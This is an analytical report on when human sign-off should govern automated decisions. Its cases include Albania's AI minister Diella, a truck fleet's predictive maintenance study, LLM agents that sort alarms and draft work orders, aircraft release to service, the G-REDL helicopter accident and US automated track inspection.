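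With software, a firm can rerun last year's purchases under the old rule and the new one, and list which suppliers would have won or lost business. This is one advantage over a human buyer, whose decisions nobody can rerun this way.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an animated character called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that a presidential decree had authorised Rama to create a virtual ministry, and that Diella had worked since January as an assistant on the government's website for public services.

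There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract. In February 2026, Shehu reported that it was technically still a chatbot. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency said in September that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely drafted. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement.

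People therefore still approve the awards. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, its account of the new purchasing model, the government's Media and Information Agency promises that technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions. In the same account, Rama says the government is ready to start building the system. Diella is to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to supply them. It is also to oversee the technical requirements, the budget limits and the assessment of bids. Collecting documents carries little risk and may make forgery harder. The other tasks could decide who wins, so they need much closer control.

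Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the government agency that developed and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026, the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but no indictment had followed. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the system for wrongdoing.

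The case shows why a firm or government should look at who controls an AI system that judges tenders. An Alfa Press article relaying *New York Times* reporting raises the question of whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore signs of corruption or give it inaccurate data. If the allegations are true, people with that kind of access had already rigged tenders by other means. The case does not show whether AI makes tenders more or less corrupt, because the AI has not yet judged any.

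Software that compares bids would also miss some of the alleged crimes. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to force him to withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The tender records would show only that he had withdrawn the appeals.

Rama has answered some of the criticism by promising that people can check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports this promise and Rama's announcement of a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. A losing bidder who can check the scores can find errors in the arithmetic, but to find favouritism they would also need to see who wrote the criteria and whether anyone changed them after the first bids came in. Albania's main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for any decision Diella makes.

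Rama also cites progress that cannot be due to AI. By his figures, tenders without prior publication fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in Albania attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures help to spot a lack of competition, but a tender with requirements written for one firm can still attract several losing bids.

### Moving the approval to the rules, the supplier list and the data

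Approval should no longer be given purchase by purchase when software applies fixed criteria to many similar purchases and no employee can influence the individual result. An approver can then help prevent fraud only by confirming that the software followed its rules, which other software can check. The case for this change is stronger if prices are easy to compare, because a later audit then has a good chance of finding a contract that was steered to a particular supplier.

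Suppose a firm's software makes 2,000 such purchases a year and approving each one costs $15 in time and delay, for a total of $30,000. The firm could instead check each change to its criteria, supplier list or reference prices. With 60 changes a year and $200 spent checking each, it would spend $12,000. Each check could be far more thorough than an approval, and purchases would no longer have to wait.

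The firm should require a sign-off for any change to the scoring weights, the tolerances, the approval thresholds, the agent's instructions or a supplier's bank account. For a rule change, the approver should see the results of rerunning past purchases under the new rule. In the furniture example, B would gain a contract and the buyer would pay $15,000 more. The person who asked for the change would then have to explain why B's experience is worth that much. For a new bank account, the approver should call the supplier on a number the firm already had, because a fraudster can put a false number on the request.

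The approver must not be the person who asked for the change, anyone who deals with the suppliers it affects, or the administrator who can edit the software. The administrator should also be unable to alter the record of changes. In a small firm, the owner or an outside accountant may be the only person eligible to approve changes. The criteria for a tender should be final before anyone opens a bid, because changes made after that are much easier to tailor to a particular firm.

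Some purchases still need individual approval. Somebody writes the requirements for a one-off contract, such as a new production line, specifically for that purchase, so checking the rules means checking the purchase itself. Purchases where an employee overrides the software's choice of supplier also need approval, because a person is making the decision again. The firm should set a deadline for these approvals and publish how often each approver misses it, because an approver who regularly takes weeks may cost the firm more than the fraud would.

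## Equipment warnings and work orders: when technicians should decide

Purchase approvals often exist to prevent dishonesty, but the usual difficulty in maintenance is uncertainty. A technician has to decide whether a repair is worth its cost when the breakdown it would prevent may never happen. The most detailed evidence on how well technicians make this decision comes from a fleet of about 700 heavy trucks. Its technicians chose not to repair most of the trucks that had serious alerts, and in some of those cases they were probably right.

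### From sensor readings to a warning

Harris and Yellen (2024) report in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* that a heavy truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements on a typical day. Its onboard computer compares them with several thousand factory rules and issues a fault code when, for example, the air entering the turbocharger is unusually hot. The median truck in their study issued 136 fault codes a month. Each technician in the study looks after 30 to 60 trucks. At the median rate, 45 trucks produce about 6,000 codes a month, and the technicians say most of them are false alarms.

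To build software that predicts breakdowns, an engineer summarizes each truck's sensor data for each past week with a few figures per sensor, such as the highest, lowest and average reading, then adds the fault codes and the time since the last repair. The engineer also marks which weeks had a breakdown. A learning program finds patterns that distinguish the weeks with breakdowns from the rest, and uses them to estimate the probability of a breakdown in a new week. The software issues a warning if that probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it issues a warning for a truck at 12% but not for one at 8%.

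A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. In the plant from the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 machines will fail next month. Suppose a predictor gives 20 machines a 40% risk of failure, another 40 a 15% risk, another 100 a 3% risk, and the rest a risk well below 1%. A repair costs $500 and a breakdown $5,000, and the plant repairs every machine that gets a warning.

| Machines that get a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Misses | Cost of repairs and breakdowns |
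|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 40% | 20 | 12 | 12 | $70,000 |
| Risk of 15% or more | 60 | 46 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Risk of 3% or more | 160 | 143 | 3 | $95,000 |

The cheapest threshold follows from a simple rule. If p is the probability of failure, B the cost of a breakdown and C the cost of a repair, a repair is worthwhile when

**p × B > C, which is the same as p > C/B**

Here C/B is 10%, so the plant should repair the machines with a 15% risk of breakdown and leave those with a 3% risk alone. A firm should compare C/B with the risk of the least risky machine it repairs, rather than with precision, which averages over all the warnings. At the lowest threshold, 17 of the 160 warnings are correct, so precision is 10.6%, just above C/B. But the last 100 repairs cost $50,000 and prevent only three breakdowns, saving $15,000.

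The rule assumes that a repair always works. If it prevents only 80% of breakdowns, the risk has to exceed 12.5% to justify the repair. The rule also assumes that the technician must make the repair now or not at all, although it can often wait for a planned stop. In that case, p is only the risk of a failure before the stop. Transport Topics' *Smarter Maintenance* reports that Penske, the truck-leasing company, tries to combine such repairs with a scheduled visit or do them once the driver has finished the route.

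### Seven hundred trucks before and after a prediction tool

Harris and Yellen studied the truck fleet of a company that makes consumer goods and distributes them across the United States. In March 2020, the company bought a tool that alerts technicians when an engine component is likely to fail. The tool uses only sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could already look up, but makes them easier to use. Technicians still decided on every repair. The study compares September 2019 to March 2020 with March 2021 to November 2022 and covers 21,331 truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week).

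The company sorted the alerts into high and medium severity. High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and occurred in 2.3% of the truck-weeks without a breakdown. Medium-severity alerts were clearly worse predictors. Technicians made a repair in only 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert, though this was higher than the 10.5% for all weeks.

The alerts made technicians more likely to repair a truck. Before the company had the tool, technicians were already 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair a truck in a week when its data would have triggered an alert than in the previous week. With the tool, the difference was 26.3 points, so Harris and Yellen attribute the additional 18 points to the alerts.

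To measure technicians' judgement, Harris and Yellen inferred from repair decisions how risky technicians thought each truck was. In comparisons between a random truck-week with a breakdown and a random one without, technicians' inferred beliefs ranked the first as riskier 59.8% of the time before the tool and 70.4% of the time with it. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the researchers' own prediction model achieved 77.9%.

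Harris and Yellen then simulated 500,000 truck-years with and without the tool, keeping repair costs at their earlier level. They counted a decision as mistaken if a technician who knew the true risk would have decided differently. The tool reduced mistaken decisions from 4.3% to 1.5% of truck-weeks. It reduced estimated costs by $240 per truck a year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and by $480 if it costs $10,000. These savings are 85% of what the fleet could have saved with perfect knowledge of the risk. At the lower breakdown cost, the remaining 15% is worth $43 per truck, or about $30,000 a year for 700 trucks, so this fleet should not pay much for a better predictor.

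The whole saving came from avoiding unnecessary repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks. With the tool, the absence of an alert probably gave them a reason not to repair such trucks.

A sign-off that covers only alerts would therefore miss most of the waste. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, nine in ten repairs took place in weeks without a high-severity alert. A fleet that wants to save money should also ask technicians why they want to repair a truck without an alert.

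### If every alert led to a repair

Suppose the company had instead sent every truck with a high-severity alert to the workshop automatically. With the tool in use, trucks broke down in about 1.7% of truck-weeks. At that rate, 170 of every 10,000 truck-weeks would have a breakdown, and an alert would precede 36 of them. Another 226 truck-weeks would have an alert but no breakdown, so 36 of 262 alerts, or 14%, would be correct. If a breakdown costs $5,000, a repair after an average alert avoids an expected loss of about $700, so automatic repair is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

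This calculation assumes that every alert carries the same risk and that a repair always prevents a breakdown that week but doesn't affect later weeks. It also counts an alert as false if a technician repaired the truck and no breakdown followed, so one in seven is a low estimate.

The 14% breakdown risk can be corrected if the repaired trucks were as risky as the others before repair and none broke down afterward. All the breakdowns then come from the 63.4% of alert weeks without a repair, so the risk in those weeks is 22%. This raises the limit for an automatic repair from about $700 to $1,100. If technicians picked out the riskiest trucks for repair, the limit would be higher still.

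### What the tool left out

The tool predicted breakdowns but had no data on repair costs, which can rise when a part is out of stock or the workshop is full. Suppose the tool issues an alert at a 10% risk of breakdown, and a breakdown costs $5,000. A $900 repair is worthwhile only above a risk of 18%, so a technician should ignore an alert for a truck at 12%. A $300 repair is worthwhile above 6%, so a technician should repair a truck at 8% even without an alert. Harris and Yellen make the same argument in general terms. Even the best possible yes-or-no alert would leave technicians with a decision to make, because costs vary.

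Their estimates can be used to calculate roughly what that decision is worth. With the tool in use, the effective cost of a repair averaged $575, or 11.5% of the cost of a breakdown, with a standard deviation of about $510. The table compares the gain from repairing after every alert with the gain from repairing only when it is worthwhile, assuming the technician knows each cost exactly. Both gains are relative to never repairing.

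| | Risk of 14% per alert | Risk of 22% per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per alert if the fleet always repairs | $130 | $540 |
| Gain per alert if the technician decides | $270 | $580 |
| Share of alerts the technician should ignore | 39% | 13% |

The technician's decision is therefore worth between about $40 and $140 per alert, far more than a few minutes of the technician's time costs. This assumes that costs follow the distribution in Harris and Yellen's model whether or not there is an alert that week. The technicians left 63% of alerted trucks unrepaired, more than either column supports. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, unless many alerts carried a much lower risk than the average.

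A firm can give its software some of the missing information, since workshop backlogs and parts stocks are usually in its records already, but this may not replace the technician's knowledge. Harris and Yellen had data on each workshop's location and backlog, the month and local wages, but these explained almost none of the variation in the repair costs they estimated. The remaining variation reflects either circumstances that only the technicians knew or the technicians' inconsistency.

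### How far to trust the trucking study

The study compares one fleet before and after it adopted the tool, with a pandemic in between and no second fleet without the tool. In the raw figures, repairs fell from 10.8% to 10.5% of truck-weeks and breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%, but neither change was statistically significant. Harris and Yellen explain this by higher costs, since the average repair became $128 more expensive and workshops had about 12% more open work orders per truck. This is plausible, but it means the saving of $240 to $480 comes from a model of what would have happened at the old costs, and the company could not have found it in its accounts.

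The model also assumes that technicians know the cost of each repair. If a technician overlooks an alert, the model may treat this as a sensible response to an expensive repair. The 1.5% rate of mistakes could therefore be too low.

Harris and Yellen also assume that technicians know nothing about the risk of a breakdown beyond what is in the data. They justify this by pointing to the many sensors on modern trucks. But a driver may report a burning smell, and a technician may remember that a truck came back twice with the same leak. The study can't measure the value of such private information because its method assumes technicians have none. The assumption would be clearly wrong for an older machine with two sensors.

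An earlier version of the study appears in Yellen's 2023 thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics*. It used a different estimation method and found that the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs, compared with 85% in the 2024 version. The two figures are reassuringly close, though they come from the same research project. Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a July CV.

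Trucking companies tend to report how many breakdowns they prevent. According to Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance*, the American carrier Knight-Swift uses predictive tools to prevent up to 15 tows a month. A buyer would also need to know how many unnecessary repairs the company made to prevent them. In Harris and Yellen's simulation, a useful tool would have looked slightly harmful if judged by the number of breakdowns it prevented.

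### Agents that sort alarms and draft work orders

Language-model agents can read past repair notes as well as sensor data, which could help with false alarms. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that less than 20% of alarms in the process industry are informative. Existing monitoring systems detect most faults but also raise many alarms for other reasons. In interviews, analysts from two large companies in northern Sweden and an international equipment supplier asked for fewer false alarms, especially from faulty cables and sensors.

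The proposed agent searches for earlier cases with similar signals and shows what analysts wrote about them. It has no reliable model of how a fault will develop, so its advice on when to repair is based on how people handled similar cases. Only one experienced analyst helped the researchers judge their preliminary results. This evidence justifies trying the agent as a search tool, but not letting it dismiss alarms.

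A plant considering automatic dismissal can compare the analyst time it would save with the cost of missing informative alarms. Suppose the agent dismisses 600 of 1,000 alarms, including 10 of the 200 informative ones. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alarm and costs $60 an hour, the agent saves 200 hours, or $12,000. Dismissal is worthwhile only if the 10 missed alarms cost the plant less than $1,200 each on average. A single ruined gearbox could cost more than the agent saves, so the plant should start with alarms for cable and sensor faults on machines that are cheap to repair.

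*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* describes an agent that researchers at IBM developed with real data from 11 chillers, machines that cool water for large buildings. The agent can recommend a work order when certain alerts are frequent or severe, and suggest which jobs to do together. It can also forecast work orders from past ones. On one chiller in 2017, unplanned repairs were concentrated in the summer. This pattern helps a manager plan staffing for July, but a technician still has to find out what is wrong with a particular chiller.

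Data from 11 chillers can show that an agent produces sensible work orders, but not that it rarely produces harmful ones. A firm would need about 3,000 work orders without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000, far more than the 140 or so questions in *AssetOpsBench*. Until a firm has such a record, a technician should read each drafted work order before anyone acts on it. This adds little work, because the technician must read the order anyway to do the job.

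### Sorting reports from staff

Many maintenance jobs begin with a written report, such as "pump 4 is noisy again". Somebody has to read it and decide how urgent the job is and who should do it. Language models can take over at least some of this reading. The IBM system sorts old, unlabelled work orders into 137 failure and maintenance codes. Penske is testing software that interprets written notes and transcribes spoken ones for repair orders, which should reduce supervisors' paperwork, according to Transport Topics.

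Screening new reports is riskier than labelling old ones, because the label determines whether anybody looks at the machine. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 reports a year, its software marks 8,000 as routine, and a supervisor reads only the other 2,000. Even if the plant checked a random sample of 300 routine reports and found no mistakes, the software could still be mislabelling up to 80 urgent reports as routine each year.

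A plant can limit this risk by allowing the software to raise the priority of a report but not to lower it. A mistake then wastes some of the supervisor's time instead of hiding a fault. Ordinary code can also send a person every report that mentions smoke, a leak or brakes. Later, the plant can let the software close routine reports, starting with those where a delay does no harm, such as a report of a broken office chair.

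### Recording what technicians find

Technicians' findings can improve the predictor if the firm records them carefully. *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021) describes a monitoring centre for X-ray scanners, where specialists work around the clock to review each alert. When they label an alert a false alarm, the developers use that label to retrain the model. In the case the paper describes, the alerts helped the specialists diagnose a scanner remotely, so they did not have to travel to it.

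A technician may label an alert as false when it was only early. Suppose a bearing shows no visible wear in March, the technician marks the alert as a false alarm, and the bearing fails in June. Retraining on that label would make the model less likely to flag early wear. The technician should therefore record what the inspection found, and the firm should add later whether the machine failed. The firm should also record "ignored because the part was out of stock" separately from "inspected and found healthy". A stock shortage is not evidence that the machine was healthy, so treating the ignored alert as a false alarm would make the model's predictions worse.

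Experts can also add rules. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) combined a model that predicted failures in office computers with experts' rules, which improved the experimental results. The researchers project that their system, which had been sending notifications for a year, could eventually cut users' complaints by up to 50%. A failed office computer costs far less than a failed truck, so a firm can tolerate more mistakes while it learns.

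In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses two case studies to describe ten ways of organising people around predictive maintenance. He argues that adopting AI often requires specialists to interpret its output together and refine the rules. He also says a firm can either use only highly reliable systems or accept less reliable ones under strict human oversight. A fleet operator whose alerts are right one time in seven has in effect chosen the second strategy. Its staff need time for that oversight, for example in a short monthly meeting about the alerts that technicians ignored and the breakdowns that came without an alert.

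### Inspecting, ordering, repairing and stopping

A warning that is too weak to justify a repair may still justify an inspection. Suppose a plant gets warnings about 100 machines, and 14 of the warnings are correct. A repair costs $900 and a breakdown costs $5,000. Repairing all 100 machines costs $90,000 and avoids $70,000 in breakdown costs, so the plant loses $20,000.

Now suppose a technician first inspects each machine for $80, finds 11 of the 14 real faults, and wrongly sends 4 of the 86 healthy machines for repair. The inspections cost $8,000 and the 15 repairs cost $13,500, but the plant avoids breakdowns that would have cost $55,000. It gains $33,500 from the same warnings.

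The next table applies this reasoning to other actions, again with invented figures. The last column gives the risk above which the action is better than doing nothing.

| Action after a warning | Loss if the machine would not have failed | Gain if it would have failed | Worthwhile above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, and repair if necessary | $80, and occasionally a needless repair | $4,100 if the inspection finds the fault, minus $80 | 4% |
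| Order a part that the plant can return | $50 | $1,200 less waiting | 4% |
| Order a part made for this machine | $4,000 | $1,200 less waiting | 77% |
| Repair without inspecting | $900 | $4,100 | 18% |
| Stop the machine | $8,000 | $60,000 | 12% |

Inspections are the best candidates for automatic work orders because they are cheap and the technician who carries one out can still decide against a repair. The software should still limit how many it books, because each visit costs more when the workshop is full. When technicians are busy, it should book inspections only for the riskiest machines.

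Whether software should order a part on its own depends mainly on whether the plant can return the part or use it elsewhere. A standard filter will be useful sooner or later, so a mistaken order costs little. But a technician should confirm the diagnosis before the software orders a shaft made for one machine. Some parts take months to arrive, however. If ordering early would save $40,000 of lost production instead of $1,200, even the $4,000 shaft is worth ordering when the chance of needing it is about 9%.

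Technicians should usually decide on repairs. One has to open the machine anyway, so leaving the decision to them adds little delay, whereas a server can restart automatically without a technician. The exception is a cheap, standard job whose cost hardly varies. If there is a 14% risk of a $5,000 breakdown, a $150 sensor replacement can go straight into a work order, because almost nothing a technician knows about the replacement's cost would change the decision.

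Stopping a machine is the hardest case, because a needless stop and a failure to stop are both expensive, and there may be little time to decide. The table uses the figures from the earlier shutdown example, in which requiring a sign-off was worthwhile only if more than about 47% of the stops were needless. If only one in seven warnings is correct, 86% of the stops are needless, so a person should check first. If the software's warnings are mostly correct, it should stop the machine immediately. A plant can also let the software slow the machine while a technician checks it, which costs less than a full stop and may prevent the worst damage. Restarting can wait for a person, and for some equipment the law requires a person to release it.

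Technicians also need to be able to open a work order without a warning. In the trucking study, almost four in five breakdowns came without a high-severity alert. If only the software can open work orders, a technician cannot open one when a driver reports a burning smell.

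## Equipment whose failure can kill: inspection and return to service

When a helicopter gearbox or a railway track fails, people can die, and such failures are too rare for an operator to learn much from its own records. Even so, a person's approval is clearly more important when software defers a repair, lengthens the interval between inspections or returns a machine to service, because each of these decisions removes some protection and a mistake can kill people. Software can order an extra inspection or stop a machine early at little risk.

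### Adding and removing safety

Suppose software orders an extra gearbox inspection that costs $500. If the inspection is unnecessary, the operator loses $500. If the software instead lengthens the interval between inspections, and a mistaken extension carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 million accident, the average loss from a mistake is $50,000, a hundred times as much. If a review costs $40 and catches half of the mistakes, reviewing the extra inspections is worthwhile only if more than 16% of them are unnecessary, while reviewing the extensions is worthwhile if more than 0.16% of them are mistaken.

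Operators also discover an unnecessary inspection sooner than a mistaken extension. A technician who inspects a healthy gearbox knows the same day that it didn't need inspecting, and after enough such visits somebody will complain. After a mistaken extension, the gearbox usually runs for months without trouble, so the decision looks good until the accident.

Requiring approval for an extra inspection can make a machine less safe, because a busy manager may refuse the request or leave it unanswered over a weekend. It is better to let the software book the inspection and require a signature from anyone who wants to cancel it. The same applies to stopping a machine early, provided that the machine is safe once stopped, unlike an aircraft engine in flight.

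Some proposals add one protection and remove another, such as a plan to replace a manual inspection with a sensor. The operator can install the sensor immediately and decide later, on separate evidence, whether to end the manual inspection.

### Repairs that introduce faults

An unnecessary repair can be dangerous, because a technician who takes a machine apart may put it back together wrongly. In May 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil after it left Miami. During a routine check meant to find engine wear early, mechanics had fitted the engines' magnetic chip detectors, plugs that catch metal particles in the oil, without their rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed.

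Suppose one repair in 20,000 introduces a fault that causes an accident. If a warning means that the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, repairing it removes about 20 times as much risk as it adds. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the repair makes an accident five times as likely. Automatic repairs could therefore do harm when the predictor gives mostly false alarms, like the one in the truck fleet.

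The distinction still holds if it applies to each step of the job. Checking sensor data adds protection without touching the machine, but taking the machine apart can make it less safe until someone has checked the reassembly. Software can therefore order many repairs, but a person should approve the return to service, even if the repair was unnecessary.

Software that groups jobs to save time should also be restricted from assigning one mechanic the same job on every engine during one visit, because a single misunderstanding can disable them all. US rules already restrict this kind of duplicated work on aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport.

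### Who can release an aircraft

Aviation rules require human approval before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance. In the United States, nobody may fly the aircraft until an authorised person or organisation has approved its return to service and someone has signed the maintenance record. Depending on the work, the approval may come from a certificated mechanic, an inspector with additional authority, a repair station or the airline. The signature covers only the work performed, so a mechanic who signs for a wheel change is not approving the engines.

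In the European Union, authorised certifying staff issue a certificate of release to service on behalf of an approved maintenance organisation. They must first verify that the organisation has properly completed the work ordered. They can't issue the certificate if they know of a problem that endangers flight safety.

If maintenance work could endanger the aircraft when done badly, US airlines must have someone other than the mechanic who did it inspect it. The inspector can find a missing seal that the mechanic, having forgotten it once, may well overlook again.

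Many helicopters carry health and usage monitoring systems, which use vibration and other data to find parts that are wearing out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, uses the term "credit" for permission to let such a system add to, replace or intervene in an accepted maintenance practice. An applicant who wants to replace an inspection must show that the data reliably indicate the part's condition, and the evidence must be stronger for parts whose failure would be more serious. European rules require vibration monitoring on many helicopters that carry passengers offshore. With the regulator's permission, a monitoring system can determine when a part needs attention, but an authorised person must still release the helicopter to service.

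### The loss of G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor of the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL came off in flight near the Scottish coast, killing all 16 people on board. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded in its 2011 report that a gear in the main gearbox had broken from fatigue.

A week before the accident, a chip detector in the gearbox had caught a metal particle. The operator's engineers discussed it with the manufacturer by telephone and email, but the investigators found that the two companies had misunderstood each other. Nobody recognised the particle as a sign that the gear was failing. Nobody opened the part of the gearbox where more debris might have been visible, and the helicopter kept flying. The monitoring detected no further sign of the damage after the particle was found.

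The gearbox also contained a ring of magnets to stop debris from spreading, which, according to the investigators, made particles less likely to reach the detector. The monitoring system therefore had little to detect, and the engineers had only one particle to judge. The system's miss and the engineers' mistake both came partly from this lack of evidence. Like the two agents in Anthropic's office shop, the monitoring and the engineers were not independent checks, so together they gave less protection than their separate error rates would suggest.

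Keeping the helicopter in service was a decision to accept less safety, although it probably felt like carrying on as normal. A safer default would be to ground the aircraft until someone has opened the gearbox or the manufacturer has explained in writing why this is unnecessary. The explanation should name the particle and the procedure it refers to, so that both companies can check that they are discussing the same problem.

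### Automated track inspection in the United States

US railroads and unions disagree about when a machine can replace an inspector. Federal rules require a person to inspect many main lines twice a week, often from a vehicle that can run on rails. A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and other sensors to take measurements such as the distance between the rails and the difference in their height. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* explains that railroads can use automated inspection as much as they like, but need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, to reduce visual inspection.

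The machine can measure the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to be accurate to within an eighth of an inch. But the machine cannot inspect switches or frogs, the castings that let wheels cross another rail. The Association of American Railroads (2025), which represents the railroads, agrees that people inspect these parts best.

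The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) compared inspection by people in vehicles with inspection by machine in field tests on two railroads, with four participants per method in each test. Neither method was better overall. The inspectors were better at finding track that needed maintenance of any kind, and the machine was better at finding safety-critical geometry faults. Both methods missed many faults because they were biased toward reporting no defect. A policy of avoiding false alarms may have contributed to this bias.

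The frequency of inspection matters too. If a fault appears at a random time and every inspection has the same chance q of finding it, the fault stays in the track for an average of

**interval × (1/q − ½)**

Suppose an inspector has an 80% chance of noticing a loose bolt in a switch but only a 5% chance of noticing that the rails are slightly too far apart. The machine can't detect the bolt, but it has a 95% chance of detecting the wide track.

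| Average time before someone finds the fault | Loose switch bolt | Slightly wide track |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector twice a week | 2.6 days | 68 days |
| Inspector once a week | 5.3 days | 137 days |
| Machine once a month | Never | 17 days |

Monthly measurement finds the wide track much sooner than either inspection schedule does. But dropping one of the two weekly visits doubles the time the bolt stays loose, and extra measurement cannot make up for that.

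### What the test programmes found

From 2018, six large railroads tested relying more on automated track measurement and less on visual inspection. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), each first asked for 12 to 18 months, but none met its schedule, and the programmes took 18 to 32 months. The report concludes that visual inspection is still necessary because no combination of available technologies can detect every defect covered by the rules.

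Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a comment supporting a waiver, cites results from the railroads' own research company. On the test routes, defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, and track-caused derailments on main tracks fell from 11 to 3 a year. The three derailments occurred either while inspectors still visited twice a week or while testing was inactive, and none was caused by the kind of fault that automated inspection is meant to detect.

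This is good but not conclusive evidence for adding measurement. If the derailment figures are counts from single years, chance alone would produce a change this large about 6% of the time. The evidence for reducing visual inspection is weaker, because several railroads never went below the required frequency during their tests (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025), so there were few opportunities for reduced inspection to cause an accident.

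Both sides also cite defect counts that favor their position. The Association of American Railroads cites one test in which automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a letter from the track workers' union, reports that in the first month of data under a new waiver, people found about 3,573 defects and machines found about 454.

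A test will favour the machine if it covers only geometry defects, and the inspectors if it counts all defects. Before the pilot programmes, inspectors on the test routes had found 422 geometry defects, less than 4% of the total, and 10,645 other defects. Many of the others were in switches and special track that the machine can't inspect.

The union's count also doesn't account for how often each method covers the track. If people inspected every mile weekly and machines measured it monthly, people covered the track more than four times as often, so finding 7.9 times as many defects means they found about 1.8 times as many per mile inspected. This is a rough estimate because the actual schedules may have differed, and the count doesn't measure how dangerous the defects were.

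### The 2025 waiver

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked the regulator to let its members reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month if they measured the track monthly. It argued that they would find defects earlier and that fewer inspectors would get hurt. SMART-TD (2025), a union that represents about 100,000 transport workers, strongly opposed the request. BMWED, the track workers' union, wants automated measurement only to supplement the existing visual inspections.

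A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's view that automated inspections should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The board took this position after a 2021 derailment near Joplin, Montana, killed three people. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the board also thought a human inspector had probably missed defects there because of his workload. The accident is therefore a reason to keep human inspectors and give them enough time.

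The Federal Railroad Administration wrote in a proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), that measurement was no substitute for visual inspection. In December 2025, it granted a five-year waiver as a compromise. A railroad can now inspect visually once a week instead of twice if it measures the track at least monthly. A trained person must review the measurements, and the railroad must verify each defect at the track. It must also protect trains from the defect within 24 hours, for example by lowering the speed limit.

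If measurement finds more than 2 defects per 100 miles, the railroad has to go back to two visual inspections a week until the rate falls. A stricter limit of 0.1 per 100 miles applies to severe defects. The regulator warns railroads against gaming these defect limits by lowering the speed limit just before a measurement and raising it again without a repair. The rules allow larger deviations at lower speeds, so the same track would show fewer defects.

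These limits are useful, but they cover only geometry. If loose switch bolts became more common because inspectors visited less often, the measured defect rate would not rise. The regulator will receive reports of derailments and of the defects that inspectors find, and it can pause the waiver. A more direct test would keep the second weekly visit on randomly chosen stretches of track. Any serious faults that inspectors found on those visits but the machine did not detect would show what a railroad would miss by dropping the second visit elsewhere.

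Based on its reading of the railroads' reports, the union BMWED says BNSF left more than 1,000 miles unmeasured in the first month under the waiver. The union also says that three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects and that the railroad reported three derailments on track under the waiver. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the derailments were related to fewer inspections.

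Such figures can easily mislead, as derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports four derailments just west of the city this year, two of them after the waiver took effect there in August. But Norfolk Southern says it has not reduced its visual inspections in the region, so these derailments are not evidence against reducing them. For the same reason, the regulator will not accept a railroad's data as evidence that fewer inspections are safe if the railroad has not reduced its own.

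### Replacing an inspection or keeping both

A machine can replace a human inspection if running both on the same equipment has confirmed that the machine finds every serious fault the inspection finds, at least as early. An operator should keep both if each finds dangerous faults that the other misses. A machine can also replace only part of an inspection. For example, a railroad may no longer need a person to measure the distance between the rails on plain track, but it still needs one to examine the switches.

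The operator must also show that accidents have not become more frequent, which takes far longer than most trials last. The table is for an operator who knows the old failure rate exactly, accepts a 5% risk of missing an increase of the stated size, and wants an 80% chance of passing the test if nothing has changed.

| Increase to rule out | Failures expected at the old rate | Hours needed at one failure per million hours |
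|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 10 | 10 million |
| 50% | 34 | 34 million |
| 25% | 115 | 115 million |

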